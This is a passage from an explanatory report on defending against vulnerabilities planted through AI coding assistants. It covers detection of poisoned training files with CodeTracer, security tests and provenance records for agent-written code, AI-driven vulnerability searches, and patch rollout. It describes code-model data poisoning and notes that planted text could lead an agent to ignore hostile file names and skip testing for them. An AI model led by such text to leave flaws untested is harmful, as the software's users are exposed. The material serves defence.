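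In most tests, Gao and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones (140 for TrojanPuzzle, which needs several versions of each file). CodeTracer missed at most 3 percent of the poisoned files on average. The attacks succeeded at most 3 percent of the time after the flagged files were removed from the training data. Each investigation took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

CodeTracer's false-positive rate looks close to zero, but the tool can still flag many clean files. In one test it flagged 40, twice the number of planted files. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that a low rate means little unless the clean files include code that resembles the poisoned code.

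CodeTracer looks for files that share the unsafe behaviour, and doesn't measure whether a file caused the model to learn it. It could therefore flag an insecure file written by an honest programmer. Deleting that file from the training data would probably do no harm, but accusing the programmer of planting a vulnerability would be harmful. An attacker could also submit a false report to get good files removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a person check the reports.

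The larger obstacle is that someone has to notice the bad code first. CodeTracer can't help with a flaw that everyone has overlooked.

### Attacking the program and recording what shaped it

A security test that uploads a file with a malicious name could catch the portal's missing check if the company repeats the test before every release.

Someone other than the agent that wrote the page should choose which attacks to test, since text that led the agent to ignore hostile file names could also keep it from testing for them. The tests should run in a sandbox without valuable keys, because this defence against planted vulnerabilities also gives malicious code in the project another chance to run.

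A record of each change would help with both risks after an attack. It would list the model and its version, the files, web pages and stored memories the model read, the commands it ran, and the person who approved the result. If the company found the attacker's comment in the sample code, it could look up every session in which the model had read that comment. The company might then have to recheck 12 changes instead of a year's work, and it would know which keys the model could have used during those sessions.

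Records of what the model read take up space and may contain secrets, and the assistants that Štorek and colleagues surveyed don't let users keep them. Even a complete record wouldn't show which part of the input caused the flaw in the code.

### AI systems that search whole code bases

An AI system can search a finished program for vulnerabilities without information about who caused them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports a search of more than 1,000 open-source projects with the company's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 90.6 percent as real and 62.4 percent as high or critical.

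Fixing the flaws has gone much more slowly. By 2 November Anthropic had 37,966 findings and had marked 217 as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Most of the findings had not yet reached a maintainer, so it is fairer to count only those that had. Figures in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) put these at about 5,080, excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, of which roughly 4 percent had been fixed.

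VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and is sceptical of the project. It has also counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, so Anthropic's list probably leaves out some fixes. Even so, there are too few people to check and repair flaws. Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 findings. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that on 1 October Google stopped accepting submissions to its reward programme for open-source flaws, after a large increase in invalid reports.

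The quality of the findings is also uncertain. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 25 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were minor. This result and Anthropic's 90.6 percent could both be right, because curl is only one project and Anthropic's figure covers only findings its model had rated as serious. Outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic has withheld most of the details. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) criticises that decision.

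Companies that search their own code can fix it sooner. Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The portal's owner could do the same, while the maintainer of a free library might have to deal with the reports alone.

Attackers can use the same kind of tools. *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can also turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before a fix is ready.

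The PHP vulnerabilities of October 2026 show both effects. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, the PHP Foundation had known about the underlying weakness since 2024 but couldn't find a way to exploit it. Researchers using OpenAI's tools found one within two weeks. Their work let the maintainers repair a serious flaw, but it also created a working attack that could leak.

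Tools that find vulnerabilities favour defenders somewhat more when the vulnerability was planted. Whoever planted the flaw already knows about it and gains little from a tool that finds it, whereas a defender or a rival criminal may gain a lot. Wider searching should therefore shorten the time in which only the planter can exploit the flaw. The victims benefit only if a defender finds the flaw before a rival criminal does and a fix reaches them.

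None of these reports tested planted flaws, so the size of the effect is unknown. Suppose a monthly search has a 20 percent chance of finding the portal's missing check. If each search were independent, the flaw would have a 21 percent chance of surviving seven months (0.8⁷). If the same model always missed the same flaws, the flaw's chance of surviving would stay at 80 percent, however often the company searched. An attacker who practised against that model could raise that chance further.

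### Cancelling a key or patching every copy

After direct execution, the company can do most of the recovery itself. It cancels every key the agent could reach, issues new ones, and checks the logs to see what the thief did with the old ones. It also rebuilds the machine from a clean copy, since the command may have installed something that survives a restart. This can take hours, though mistakes are easy, as Cline's developers found when they cancelled the wrong key. The company can't take back data the thief has already copied.

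If the thief used a key to publish a malicious version of a library, the registry can at least withdraw that version in one step. Sundararajan's *Black October* reports that a compromised version of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting programs to language models, was quarantined within hours. Everyone who had installed it would still have to clean up their own machines.

A planted vulnerability may take only a minute to fix in the source code, but the fix has to reach every installed copy. Suppose the portal has 300 customers, and each month half of those still running the flawed version install the new one. After three months, about 38 would still be exposed, and the company may not know who they are. If the flaw is in a library, other developers have to release new versions of their own products before their users can install the fix.

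PHP's maintainers and their partners took about two months to prepare the October fix. It did not cover PHP 8.1 and older, so sites running those versions had to rely on volunteers or upgrade. Details of the attack leaked before the fix was out, and Sundararajan cites a claim by Cloudflare's chief executive that attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

The contrast is smaller for a company that runs its software only on its own servers, because it can replace the flawed version everywhere in one day. But if an attacker has already used the flaw to break into a server, the owner also has to revoke keys and rebuild the machine, as after direct execution. The company that wrote the code also has to find the comment, instruction file or model that caused the flaw, or the next upload page may have the same one.
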